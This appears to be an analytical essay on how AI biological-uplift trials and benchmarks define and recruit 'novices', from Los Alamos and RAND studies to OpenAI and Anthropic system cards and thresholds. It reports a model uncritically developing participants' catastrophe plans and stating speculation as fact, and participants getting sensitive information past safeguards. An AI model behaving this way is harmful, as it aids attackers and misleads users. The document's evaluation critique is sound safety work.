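The paper describes the pool of Los Alamos employees as diverse but does not report anyone's education or job. In its own account of the study, Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the participants "nonexperts". That could mean physicists with doctorates or administrative staff with no scientific training, so readers cannot tell how many fit either company's definition.

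On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, even a difference this large could easily be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five people in the control group finished within two attempts, but their text describes only two, one on the first attempt and one on the second. Their table of individual results lists two people finishing on the second attempt, so three is probably the right number. The researchers had defined success as detecting the protein, but the final analysis did not detect it for one of those two people or for one person in the AI group. By that definition, three of the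 five people with AI succeeded and two of the five without.

Expert help makes these numbers harder to interpret. Specialists could help stuck volunteers write another prompt, and volunteers who failed received brief guidance before trying again. Help with prompts could make AI look more useful than it would be to someone working alone. Guidance between attempts could help both groups, and may partly explain why the control group caught up. The first attempt is therefore the better comparison, although specialists were available then too. The researchers warn against treating the control group's success as a reliable measure of what people can do unaided.

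Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone could recruit a truly representative group for this kind of study. They would rather recruit varied participants and learn how AI helps people than establish that it helps one population and not another. This is a reasonable aim for a small study, but a developer with a threshold for a particular population needs to know whether AI helps that population. The researchers also advise future studies to record each participant's demographics as fully as ethics rules allow. They did not publish such details for their own ten volunteers, so readers cannot tell whether the three people who succeeded first time with AI were scientists.

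### Other laboratory work, and newer models

Anthropic has described its own small trial in even less detail. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures in 2024, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think.

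That conclusion depends on who the eight people were, and Anthropic does not say. If they were biology students who had already done similar work in class, their success would reveal little about people without that practice. If they were programmers, their success would be more surprising. Anthropic acknowledges that easy procedures could also explain the result. In the same post, it refers to "people with basic STEM backgrounds" when explaining why it strengthened its safeguards, and to "non-experts" when describing the larger trial it was helping to fund. Most participants in that trial, by Hong and colleagues, were students without a degree.

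The UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models can write instructions for experiments that have since proved feasible in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for a virology procedure than those with only the internet. This is uplift in writing a plan, even though the institute checked feasibility in a laboratory.

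The institute also reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a language model, according to its report as quoted by Transformer. This finding and the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues could both be true, since some novices with AI succeeded at difficult tasks in that trial, but about as many succeeded without it. To show uplift, the institute's studies would need a control group that did worse. To compare them with the Boston trial, readers would also need to know how much training the novices had and whether anyone helped them.

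No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models from 2026. The closest work is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), in which RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio analyzed transcripts of participants' conversations with mid-2025 models in the earlier trial. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

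Better advice should help most with mistakes that novices cannot spot themselves. The students in the 2025 trial might therefore do better with current models, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not run another laboratory trial. Their analysis measures the quality of the advice, not whether novices with little laboratory practice can ask for it, understand it and follow it. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although pictures might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong.

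Luca Righetti, one of the researchers on that trial, argues in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that researchers should run such trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out during his. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but he says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. He expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. Active Site also suggests testing PhD students. Those in biology would have the laboratory practice that its two-week rule excluded.

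## How computer-based studies select their novices

Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to test their novices. Computer-based studies need neither, and researchers have been running them since at least 2023. Participants have included students at a technical university, researchers playing terrorists, and a film graduate.

### Students without scientific training

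*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four students and instructors spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. People with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. The chatbots supplied information about dangerous pathogens and laboratory methods. The researchers concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic agents, language models would make them widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

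Soice and colleagues describe their participants as "non-scientist" students with no relevant technical background in the life sciences. That rule would exclude a biology student but might admit a software engineer. Exactly whom it excluded is unclear, because the researchers do not list the participants' degrees or explain how they checked them. They describe the students as highly intelligent, and the class had already heard experts discuss biological risks. Other people with equally little background in biology might not have known what to ask.

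The exercise could not measure uplift because it had no control group. Participants could use search engines during the hour, but nobody attempted the same task with a search engine alone. Soice and colleagues present it as a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and acknowledge that chatbots could not yet reliably guide non-experts through the whole process.

### Teams with different kinds of experience

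*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for RAND, included the control group that the MIT exercise lacked. Its 12 "red cells" were teams of three researchers who played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Four cells had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Each cell had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. The study combined the biology and security scores into a viability score using a geometric mean, which stays low if either part of a plan is weak.

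Mouton and colleagues suggested that each red cell include a strategist, at least one person with biology experience, and one person with experience of language models, so the cells were not teams of novices. Plans from cells with AI scored 3.30 on average, slightly below the 3.52 for cells without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards.

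Three additional cells came closer to the usual idea of a novice. Members of two "crimson" cells had little experience of biology or language models but had relevant operational experience. Members of a "black" cell knew language models very well but lacked both biological and operational experience. All three worked on the same scenario with access to AI:

| Cell | Biology experience | Experience with language models | Viability score |
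|---|---|---|---|
| Red, internet only | Yes | Yes | 3.57 |
| Red, with AI (two cells) | Yes | Yes | 2.37 and 3.24 |
| Crimson, with AI (two cells) | Little | Little | 2.12 and 1.25 |
| Black, with AI | Little | Extensive | 5.24 |

The crimson cells received the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 cells, and the black cell received the highest. Neither kind of cell had biology experience, so that lack of experience alone would not have predicted their scores. The black cell was skilled with AI, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers during the exercise.

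The black cell's score is also less certain than the others. The cell started late, so only four specialists assessed its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the black cell below the best red cell, which scored 5.11. More importantly, no crimson or black cell worked without AI, so Mouton and colleagues could compare these teams with more experienced ones but could not measure how much AI had helped them.

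### OpenAI's students and experts

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with two separate groups, 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 "student-level" participants who had taken at least one university biology course. The student requirement closely matches the example of basic training in the 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework, so a trial using it could have tested the beta's High threshold directly.

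The rule set a minimum level of education but no maximum. OpenAI asked participants about their backgrounds and found that the student group was more educated and experienced than expected. The median age was 25, by which time many people have finished a first degree. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare the students with the experts.

OpenAI randomly gave half the experts and half the students GPT-4 and the internet, and gave the rest the internet alone. Everyone worked individually on five written tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. With GPT-4, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness, which measured how much of the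 necessary detail people included, was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect very large effects.

Experts therefore appeared to gain more than three times as much accuracy as students, but OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered sensitive questions directly. The larger gain could come from the experts' training, the version of the model or chance. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. This is an early example of AI appearing to close the gap between novices and experts, although the students had more education than OpenAI intended its novices to have.

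### Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trials

Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude. The company wanted tests that involved real people and closely matched the threats that worried it. Zhang and colleagues call these "novice uplift trials" and report that Anthropic ran them for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.

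According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Claude 4 trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, and those with AI used a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply AI developers with people to train and test models. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the participants' plans against a detailed rubric.

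How Anthropic recruited the participants doesn't establish that they were novices. Contractors who test AI models include specialists with doctorates as well as people with no scientific training. For the trial to test Anthropic's threshold, participants would need something like an undergraduate STEM degree and no specialist knowledge of biological weapons. Experience of testing models could also make the participants better at using AI than most people with such a degree.

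In a group of 8 to 10 people, one unusual participant can noticeably change the result. For example, if seven members of a group of eight score 20 out of 100 on their plans and the eighth, who knows the subject, scores 80, the group's average is 7.5 points higher than if all eight had scored 20. Even random assignment could easily leave one group with more biology knowledge than the other. Yet Zhang and colleagues note that the notable uplift among participants with Claude 4 contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

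Two days is also far less than the year that version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed attackers. A short trial measures the difference AI makes before people have had time to learn much.

### Who counted as a novice for Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, use the word "novice" in their title. They define novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments". They relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds and do not report testing anyone's knowledge of biology beforehand.

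Zhang and colleagues selected novices by restricting their experience of laboratory experiments, but tested their knowledge, planning and programming, with no laboratory work. A computational biologist who has analysed genetic data for years but never run an experiment would count as a novice by this definition, and might need no help with some of the coding tasks. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial, so it made sense for them to restrict experience of the techniques they were about to test.

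The study had two groups of novices, who did different work:

| | "Non-STEM" group | STEM group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 47 |
| Background | Various subjects, mostly outside science | STEM, with experience of programming in Python |
| Work | Multiple-choice and short written questions | Coding tasks and a long virology task |
| Time limit | 1.5 to 6 hours per question | 5 hours per coding task, 13 hours for the virology task |
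| Comparison | Each person alternated between working with and without AI | Each person worked either with or without AI, usually on one task |

The "non-STEM" label does not fit everyone in the smaller group. Zhang and colleagues' list of the ten participants includes a computer science student, someone who had studied computer networking and anthropology at college, a master's student in psychology specialising in neuroscience, and a graduate in sociology and kinesiology, the study of human movement. The others had degrees in English, English literature, communications, psychology, creative writing and journalism, and film. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues give English, philosophy and political science as examples of backgrounds, but no one on the list had studied philosophy or political science. In its own summary of the study, Scale AI describes the group as people from "humanities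 backgrounds", which is true of about half of them.

Most of the ten had no technical background, so neither OpenAI's current definition nor Anthropic's covers them. The computer science student comes close to Anthropic's example, and the neuroscience student might have a "relevant" background under OpenAI's definition. The group was well educated, though, as eight of the ten appear to have had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 14% of participants in the Boston laboratory trial.

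The 47 people in the STEM group resemble Anthropic's example much more closely, and the hypothetical software engineer would belong in this group. But Zhang and colleagues do not list the group's fields of study, so readers cannot tell whether any of its members had studied biology. If some had, the result would cover both people who clearly meet OpenAI's definition and people who might not.

### One headline from two groups

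Zhang and colleagues report an overall odds ratio of 4.16, which combines results from 10 people who answered questions and 47 who did longer technical tasks. Each group worked on a different set of tasks, so the results for each set show how that group did.

The ten people in the non-STEM group scored much higher with AI. They averaged 5.1% without it and 27.7% with it on a test of virology troubleshooting, and 10.4% and 41.3% on a test about working with human pathogens. Scores were low partly because participants had to identify every correct statement in a list. The group with AI also did better when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers.

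Results for the STEM group were less consistent. On one coding task, people with AI averaged 77.8% and people without it 16.7%. AI also helped significantly with a second coding task, but nobody scored any points on a third. On the long virology task, people with AI averaged 53.4% and people without it 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made little difference on the virology task because they had given participants a published paper that covered the method. Finding that paper might have been one of the hardest parts of the task for a novice, and AI could have helped with it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. These explanations are plausible, but they leave only the coding tasks as good evidence of uplift in the group closest to Anthropic's threshold.

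The evidence about people without a technical background has a different weakness: it comes from just ten people. Based on the researchers' figures for the number of questions and of people answering each one, those ten gave nearly 400 answers. Many answers from a few people can reliably show how AI affects those people, but they show much less about how it affects others with the same background.

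Comparing people with themselves rules out differences in general ability as an explanation for the gap. But the ten participants worked on the study for two months, and the time limits allowed each of them an average of about 80 hours on biology questions. What they learned from AI on one question could help them answer a later question without AI, which would make the measured uplift too small. They may also have finished the study knowing considerably more biology than when they qualified as novices.

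### Did novices with AI beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests for which they had expert scores. They give figures for two of the three in the text. Novices with AI scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the human pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

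Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on all three of these tests, or three to six times as long. Experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The comparison therefore varies training, access to AI and time at once.

Extra time alone can't explain the novices' scores, because the same people had the same hour and a half without AI and scored only 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the human pathogen test. But an extra hour might help a specialist more, since a specialist knows which papers to look for and can recognise a good answer. The experts scored 5.5 percentage points lower than the novices with AI on the virology test, and more time might have closed that gap.

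The researchers collected data for a fairer comparison by requiring each novice to submit a best guess every 30 minutes. The novices' scores at 30 minutes could then be compared with those of experts who had at most 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that the scores of novices with AI rose over time on most of the tests, including the one on human pathogens. So their average on that test at 30 minutes was probably below 41.3%, though it may still have been above the experts' 31.0%.

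Even if both groups had equal time, the comparison would not show that AI had made specialist training unnecessary, because the experts had no AI. A trial that gave models to both groups could show whether trained people still have an advantage. Zhang and colleagues can make the narrower but still important claim that, on some difficult written tests, people with little biology training and plenty of time can use AI to score higher than experts working quickly without it.

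### Novices at biology with experience of AI

Zhang and colleagues describe their participants as ranging from STEM students to "expert red teamers", people who test AI models by trying to make them produce harmful answers. They thank Scale AI's red team for its work on the study and say that most participants in the written tasks were in-person staff, so some of the ten people in the non-STEM group probably tested AI models professionally. In a note about pay, the researchers call this group "non-coding experts".

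Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information from the models. In the body of the paper, this figure is the share of people with AI who gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, according to an automated analysis of what they wrote. It would include anyone who had trouble but did not mention it. Professional testers may also find safeguards easier to deal with than a typical novice would.

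Novices who had experience with AI did not always use it well. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who used them and well above that of the experts. A novice who copied a model's answers would probably have done better than one who tried to improve on them. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, which is generally sensible but difficult for people who don't know the subject. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

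### Who could have taken part

The four hypothetical people from the comparison of thresholds would have had mixed success joining these studies. The table covers only the three studies with entry rules for individuals. It omits the study by Mouton and colleagues, who chose people for roles in teams.

| Person | Soice and colleagues | OpenAI, student group | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
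| Film graduate | Yes | No, because she has not taken a university biology course | Yes, and one participant had this degree |
| Software engineer | Probably | No, for the same reason | Yes, if he knows Python |
| Biology student | No, because her background is relevant | Yes | Probably, if a few practical classes count as "little" experience |
| Chemist with a doctorate | No, because she has graduate training in science | Unclear | Probably, because she has never worked with living cells |

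The biology student is the only one who clearly fits OpenAI's student group, but she would have had too much training to join the MIT exercise. The chemist has far more research experience than any of the other three, but she could have entered the study by Zhang and colleagues as a novice because their definition sets no limit on research experience in other sciences.

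## How evidence from specialists and benchmarks is used to judge novices

Before OpenAI and Anthropic release a model, they have to decide whether it reaches a threshold for helping novices. A trial with novices can take longer than a model stays current, so the companies rely heavily on proxy evidence from specialists who use a model or from tests of the model alone.

For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model) lists four biological evaluations for the company's threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds. All four test the model alone. The card also describes an uplift trial with human participants, but they were biologists with doctorates, and Anthropic ran the trial for a higher threshold about state weapons programmes.

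### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the four evaluations is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built from questions contributed by dozens of virologists with doctorates. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, the questions cover knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find by searching the web. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

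The expert baseline also comes from virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise while allowed to search the internet. Anthropic treats that figure as the score to watch for, and its models passed it some time ago. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 57.4% according to its system card.

Scoring higher than the experts does not make a model a better virologist, because the test covers only the part of their work that fits into a written question. The experts, who averaged 22.1%, can also do the experiments. Refusals can also affect a model's score. SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests, so it corrects for refusals when comparing models.

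By the time a model receives one of these questions, a virologist has already done much of the work by noticing that the experiment went wrong, deciding which details matter, choosing a useful picture and writing a precise question. The model's score shows how well it answers that question, which the hypothetical software engineer could not have written. If he were growing cells and they started to die, he might not notice for days, or might leave out the one detail that would explain it.

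Zhang and colleagues gave novices the same test with the questions already written, whereas participants in the Boston laboratory trial had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that biology benchmarks do not measure whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply what it tells them. Their AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. It struggled with molecular cloning, which required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials.

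Participants with AI may also have struggled to recognise wrong answers, since they were no more likely than the control group to ask for the right materials. Their confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the control group grew more confident that AI would have helped them. The AI group may have realised that some of the advice was poor without knowing which parts.

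### Trials of biologists with doctorates

For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic asked biologists to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. It describes them as "PhD-level experts" but does not explain how it recruited them. For the similar trial of Mythos Preview, it adds only that the biologists had no expertise in biological weapons or defence. That description could fit a virologist, who would be a specialist for this task, or an ecologist, who would be a scientist from another field.

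Ten people worked with Opus 4.5 and 11 worked with only the internet. The group with the model averaged 66.8% on a scoring rubric designed by Deloitte, 1.97 times the control group's average of about 34%. The group with the model also averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, where a critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the whole procedure by itself.

Anthropic had decided in advance to treat it as an important signal if the model more than doubled the average score, or if people using it averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The average score with the model was 1.97 times the control group's, just short of the first threshold. If the control group had averaged half a percentage point less, the ratio would have reached 2, and chance could easily cause a difference of that size in groups of 10 and 11. Anthropic described its thresholds as highly conservative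 and said it might revise them.

The ratio also depends on how much time people had. In an earlier trial, participants had two days instead of four, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 49.8%, or 1.82 times their control group's score, so that control group must have averaged about 27%. If Anthropic had compared the Opus 4.5 group with the two-day control group, the ratio would have been about 2.4. Anthropic instead compared each group with a control group that had the same amount of time.

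The Mythos Preview trial used a 96-point rubric and allowed 16 hours of work. Six participants could use only the internet. Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, with software tools and no human participant.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Time available | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
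| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | Not stated | 4.0 |

The figure of 5.6 for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the 5.8 in that model's own card, and Anthropic does not explain why. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had one day less, and both groups were small, so this does not show that the newer model was less useful.

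The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but nobody wrote a complete one, and even the best contained two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the protocols had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. It gives the average rubric scores only in a chart, which people have read differently. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group, while another reading gives 0.37 for the control group and 0.64 for people with Mythos Preview. The counts of critical failures are more reliable because Anthropic states them in its text. The new trial had 28 human participants, or 33 if the five agent runs are counted.

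In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with help from Mythos Preview. Graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Some participants proposed ideas that could not work, and the model developed them without questioning them.

Anthropic used the protocol trial as evidence about the threshold for state programmes in the Opus 4.5 card, but listed it as evidence about known biological weapons in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, although the trial's participants still had doctorates.

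### OpenAI's decision on o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model could help trained experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated the model Medium under the beta version of its framework. It did not rate the model High because it believed that making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. OpenAI presented this judgment as a finding that o1-preview could not give novices meaningful help, but it had no results from novices. It was still developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos when it released the model, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

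Luca Righetti, who later helped run the Boston trial, argued that these tests could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed them. On a test about correcting laboratory protocols, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, while experts with Google scored about 79%. A near-final version scored 69% on a test of tacit knowledge, for which OpenAI gave no expert score. The model was clearly behind only on a test about molecular cloning, where it scored 39% and experts scored 60%.

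Even the cloning result was hard to interpret. The test was designed to measure help for professional biologists, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice. The experts also had specialised DNA software that o1-preview lacked. And a person working with a model may do better than the model alone, for example by splitting a problem into smaller questions. On another OpenAI test, novices' scores rose from 20–30% to 50–70% with help from GPT-4o, although GPT-4o alone apparently scored close to zero. Righetti cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring between those two results.

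Righetti argued that OpenAI's results could not rule out o1-preview helping novices make weapons. He did not claim that it could. Under the framework at the time, a High rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release. The Los Alamos pilot of o1 came out more than a year later and was too small to settle the question.

### From May 2025, precaution

Anthropic took the opposite approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related content and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Its policy required the protections unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, but let it adopt them early. Anthropic said it might remove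 them if it later concluded Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 included acquisition trials, expert testing and several tests of the model alone. The acquisition trials came closest to evidence about novices, but the participants' training is not public. Anthropic later described activating its ASL-3 safeguards as "a precautionary decision" and said it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds.

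OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Ten months earlier, when it also lacked direct evidence about novices, OpenAI had rated o1-preview below High.

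Anthropic has since used firmer language, though it still does not claim a finding. For Mythos Preview, it wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. In June 2026, it wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" the capabilities in that threshold, and it took the same approach with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. "Treat" describes a decision about how to act, which Anthropic can make without having measured any effect on people with STEM degrees.

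Anthropic's more difficult judgements now concern its threshold for new weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach that threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later model, also focuses on whether the model can replace rare expertise. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on tests by experts and non-experts who found the model's judgement and ideas lacking. Experts are the right people to consult on this threshold because it concerns well-resourced teams.

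### What the step from specialists to novices leaves out

When developers use specialists to judge what a novice could do, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model gives specialists useful help, or scores higher than they do on tests.
2. A novice could get the same help from the model, notice its mistakes and carry out the work.
3. The model could therefore help a novice make a weapon.

System cards contain a good deal of evidence for the first statement but very little for the second, and the conclusion does not follow without the second. Specialists bring their own questions, laboratory skill and ability to check answers, so a trial of specialists cannot show what happens when those are missing.

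In Anthropic's expert testing of Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The median rating was 2. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal that a model could help people with basic technical backgrounds, although none of the ratings came from such people.

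The company's reason is that a model cannot reach the threshold for known weapons unless it can offer the kind of guidance a typical expert could give. If that is right, a model without this ability is below the threshold, but a model with it could still be below the threshold because novices might not be able to use the guidance. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic similarly distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can suggest that it has crossed one. If a model passes a rule-out test, that means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out.

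It does have a rule-in mark for people with basic technical backgrounds, which is a score above 80% on long virology tasks that the model completes alone. Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% on one task and 91.2% on the other. These scores are stronger evidence than results from the Virology Capabilities Test, because the model must complete a series of steps instead of answering one prepared question. But no novice took part in these tasks either, and Anthropic's leaders make the final decision after considering all the evidence.

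The specialists who tested Mythos Preview gave mixed evidence on how much it would help novices. Several independently reported that the model helped most in areas the user knew least about, which suggests that novices might gain more than specialists. One warned that this impression might be partly mistaken, because people find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field. The specialists also found that the model stated speculation as confidently as established facts and tended to elaborate on a flawed plan instead of challenging it. A novice would probably bring more flawed plans and catch fewer errors.

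In the agent runs, which had no human participant, Mythos Preview made about as many critical failures as it did with biologists who had doctorates. A novice who handed over the whole task might therefore get a written protocol about as good as the biologists', if the novice could set the task up as well as Anthropic did. Those protocols still had several critical failures each. Anthropic also emphasises the large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying out the laboratory work, which experts find difficult too.

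Evidence from specialists is much more informative about novices when the specialists fail than when they succeed. If biologists with doctorates cannot write a workable protocol with a model's help, a software engineer with the same model and the same amount of time probably can't either. There could be exceptions, because a specialist might wrongly overrule good advice that a novice would follow.

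### Why proxy evidence can still justify caution

A developer can reasonably add safeguards without proving that a model helps novices. Wrongly assuming that a model is dangerous has drawbacks, including extra computing and some blocked questions from legitimate biologists, but wrongly assuming that it is safe could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Because the second mistake is so much worse, even a modest chance of uplift can justify safeguards, and proxy evidence can be enough to show that chance exists.

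The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will help experts before it helps novices, and that uplift to experts matters more. If AI does help experts first, results from specialists can also serve as an early warning. Waiting for a clear result from novices could mean acting after better-trained people had already gained dangerous help.

This defence supports the decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent much better than the one on o1-preview. Anthropic and OpenAI used incomplete evidence to justify extra protection for the first two in 2025. OpenAI also used incomplete evidence to conclude that o1-preview did not need extra protection, but that conclusion required more certainty that novices would fail.

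Precaution also makes it harder to learn what novices can do. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that the model saturates many of the company's most concrete tests, so the company relies more on trends and personal judgement. It also says that once it has safeguards in place, it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. In its policy that took effect in July 2026, the company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. But it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, the two areas where its specialists and automated tests provide the least evidence about novices.

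## How the choice of group changes the measured uplift and the implied risk

A developer that uses results from specialists to judge AI's effect on novices has to assume something about how that effect changes with training. The simplest assumption is that the effect is the same for everyone. Even then, researchers would measure a different amount of uplift depending on whom they recruited.

### One effect, three groups

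Suppose that three groups attempt the same task and that AI doubles the odds of success in each. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2% | 3.9% | 2 | 1.96 | 1.9 points |
| Middle | 20% | 33.3% | 2 | 1.67 | 13.3 points |
| Strongest | 60% | 75% | 2 | 1.25 | 15 points |

In the middle group, for example, AI raises the odds of success from 0.25 to 0.5. Odds of 0.5 mean one success for every two failures, or a success rate of 33.3%.

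AI helps the weakest group most as measured by the risk ratio, because it almost doubles their chance of success, but the strongest group has the largest absolute gain. A developer might count a 50% relative rise in the success rate as material uplift, which the weakest group would meet and the strongest would not. The reverse would be true if the developer required a gain of 10 percentage points.

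Now suppose researchers tested only the middle group. If they added its 13.3-point gain to the weakest group's 2%, they would predict a 15.3% success rate with AI, about four times too high. If they multiplied the strongest group's 60% by the middle group's risk ratio, they would predict that everyone would succeed. The odds ratio would give the right answer for both groups, but only because the example assumes it is the same in every group.

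Another problem is that mixing the groups lowers the measured odds ratio. In a trial with equal numbers from all three, the overall success rate would rise from 27.3% to 37.4%, an odds ratio of about 1.59, even though the odds ratio within each group is 2. This happens because odds do not average in the way that success rates do.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A study can miss help that AI gives if the task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds, with or without help (a floor effect), or if almost everybody would succeed without help (a ceiling effect).

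For example, suppose that people need a skill score of 70 to complete a task and that AI adds 10 points to everyone's score. If laypeople score between 20 and 40, none will succeed even with AI. If students' scores range evenly from 50 to 80, AI will raise the share who succeed from a third to two thirds. If specialists score between 75 and 95, they will all succeed without AI. A trial that records only success would show a large effect on students and none on laypeople or specialists, even though AI added the same number of points in each group.

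The laypeople have still moved closer to the pass mark. If their scores are also spread evenly, a later model that added 40 points would put half of them above it. Finding zero uplift in a group that scores well below the pass mark is therefore weak evidence about the next model, because the success rate can stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly.

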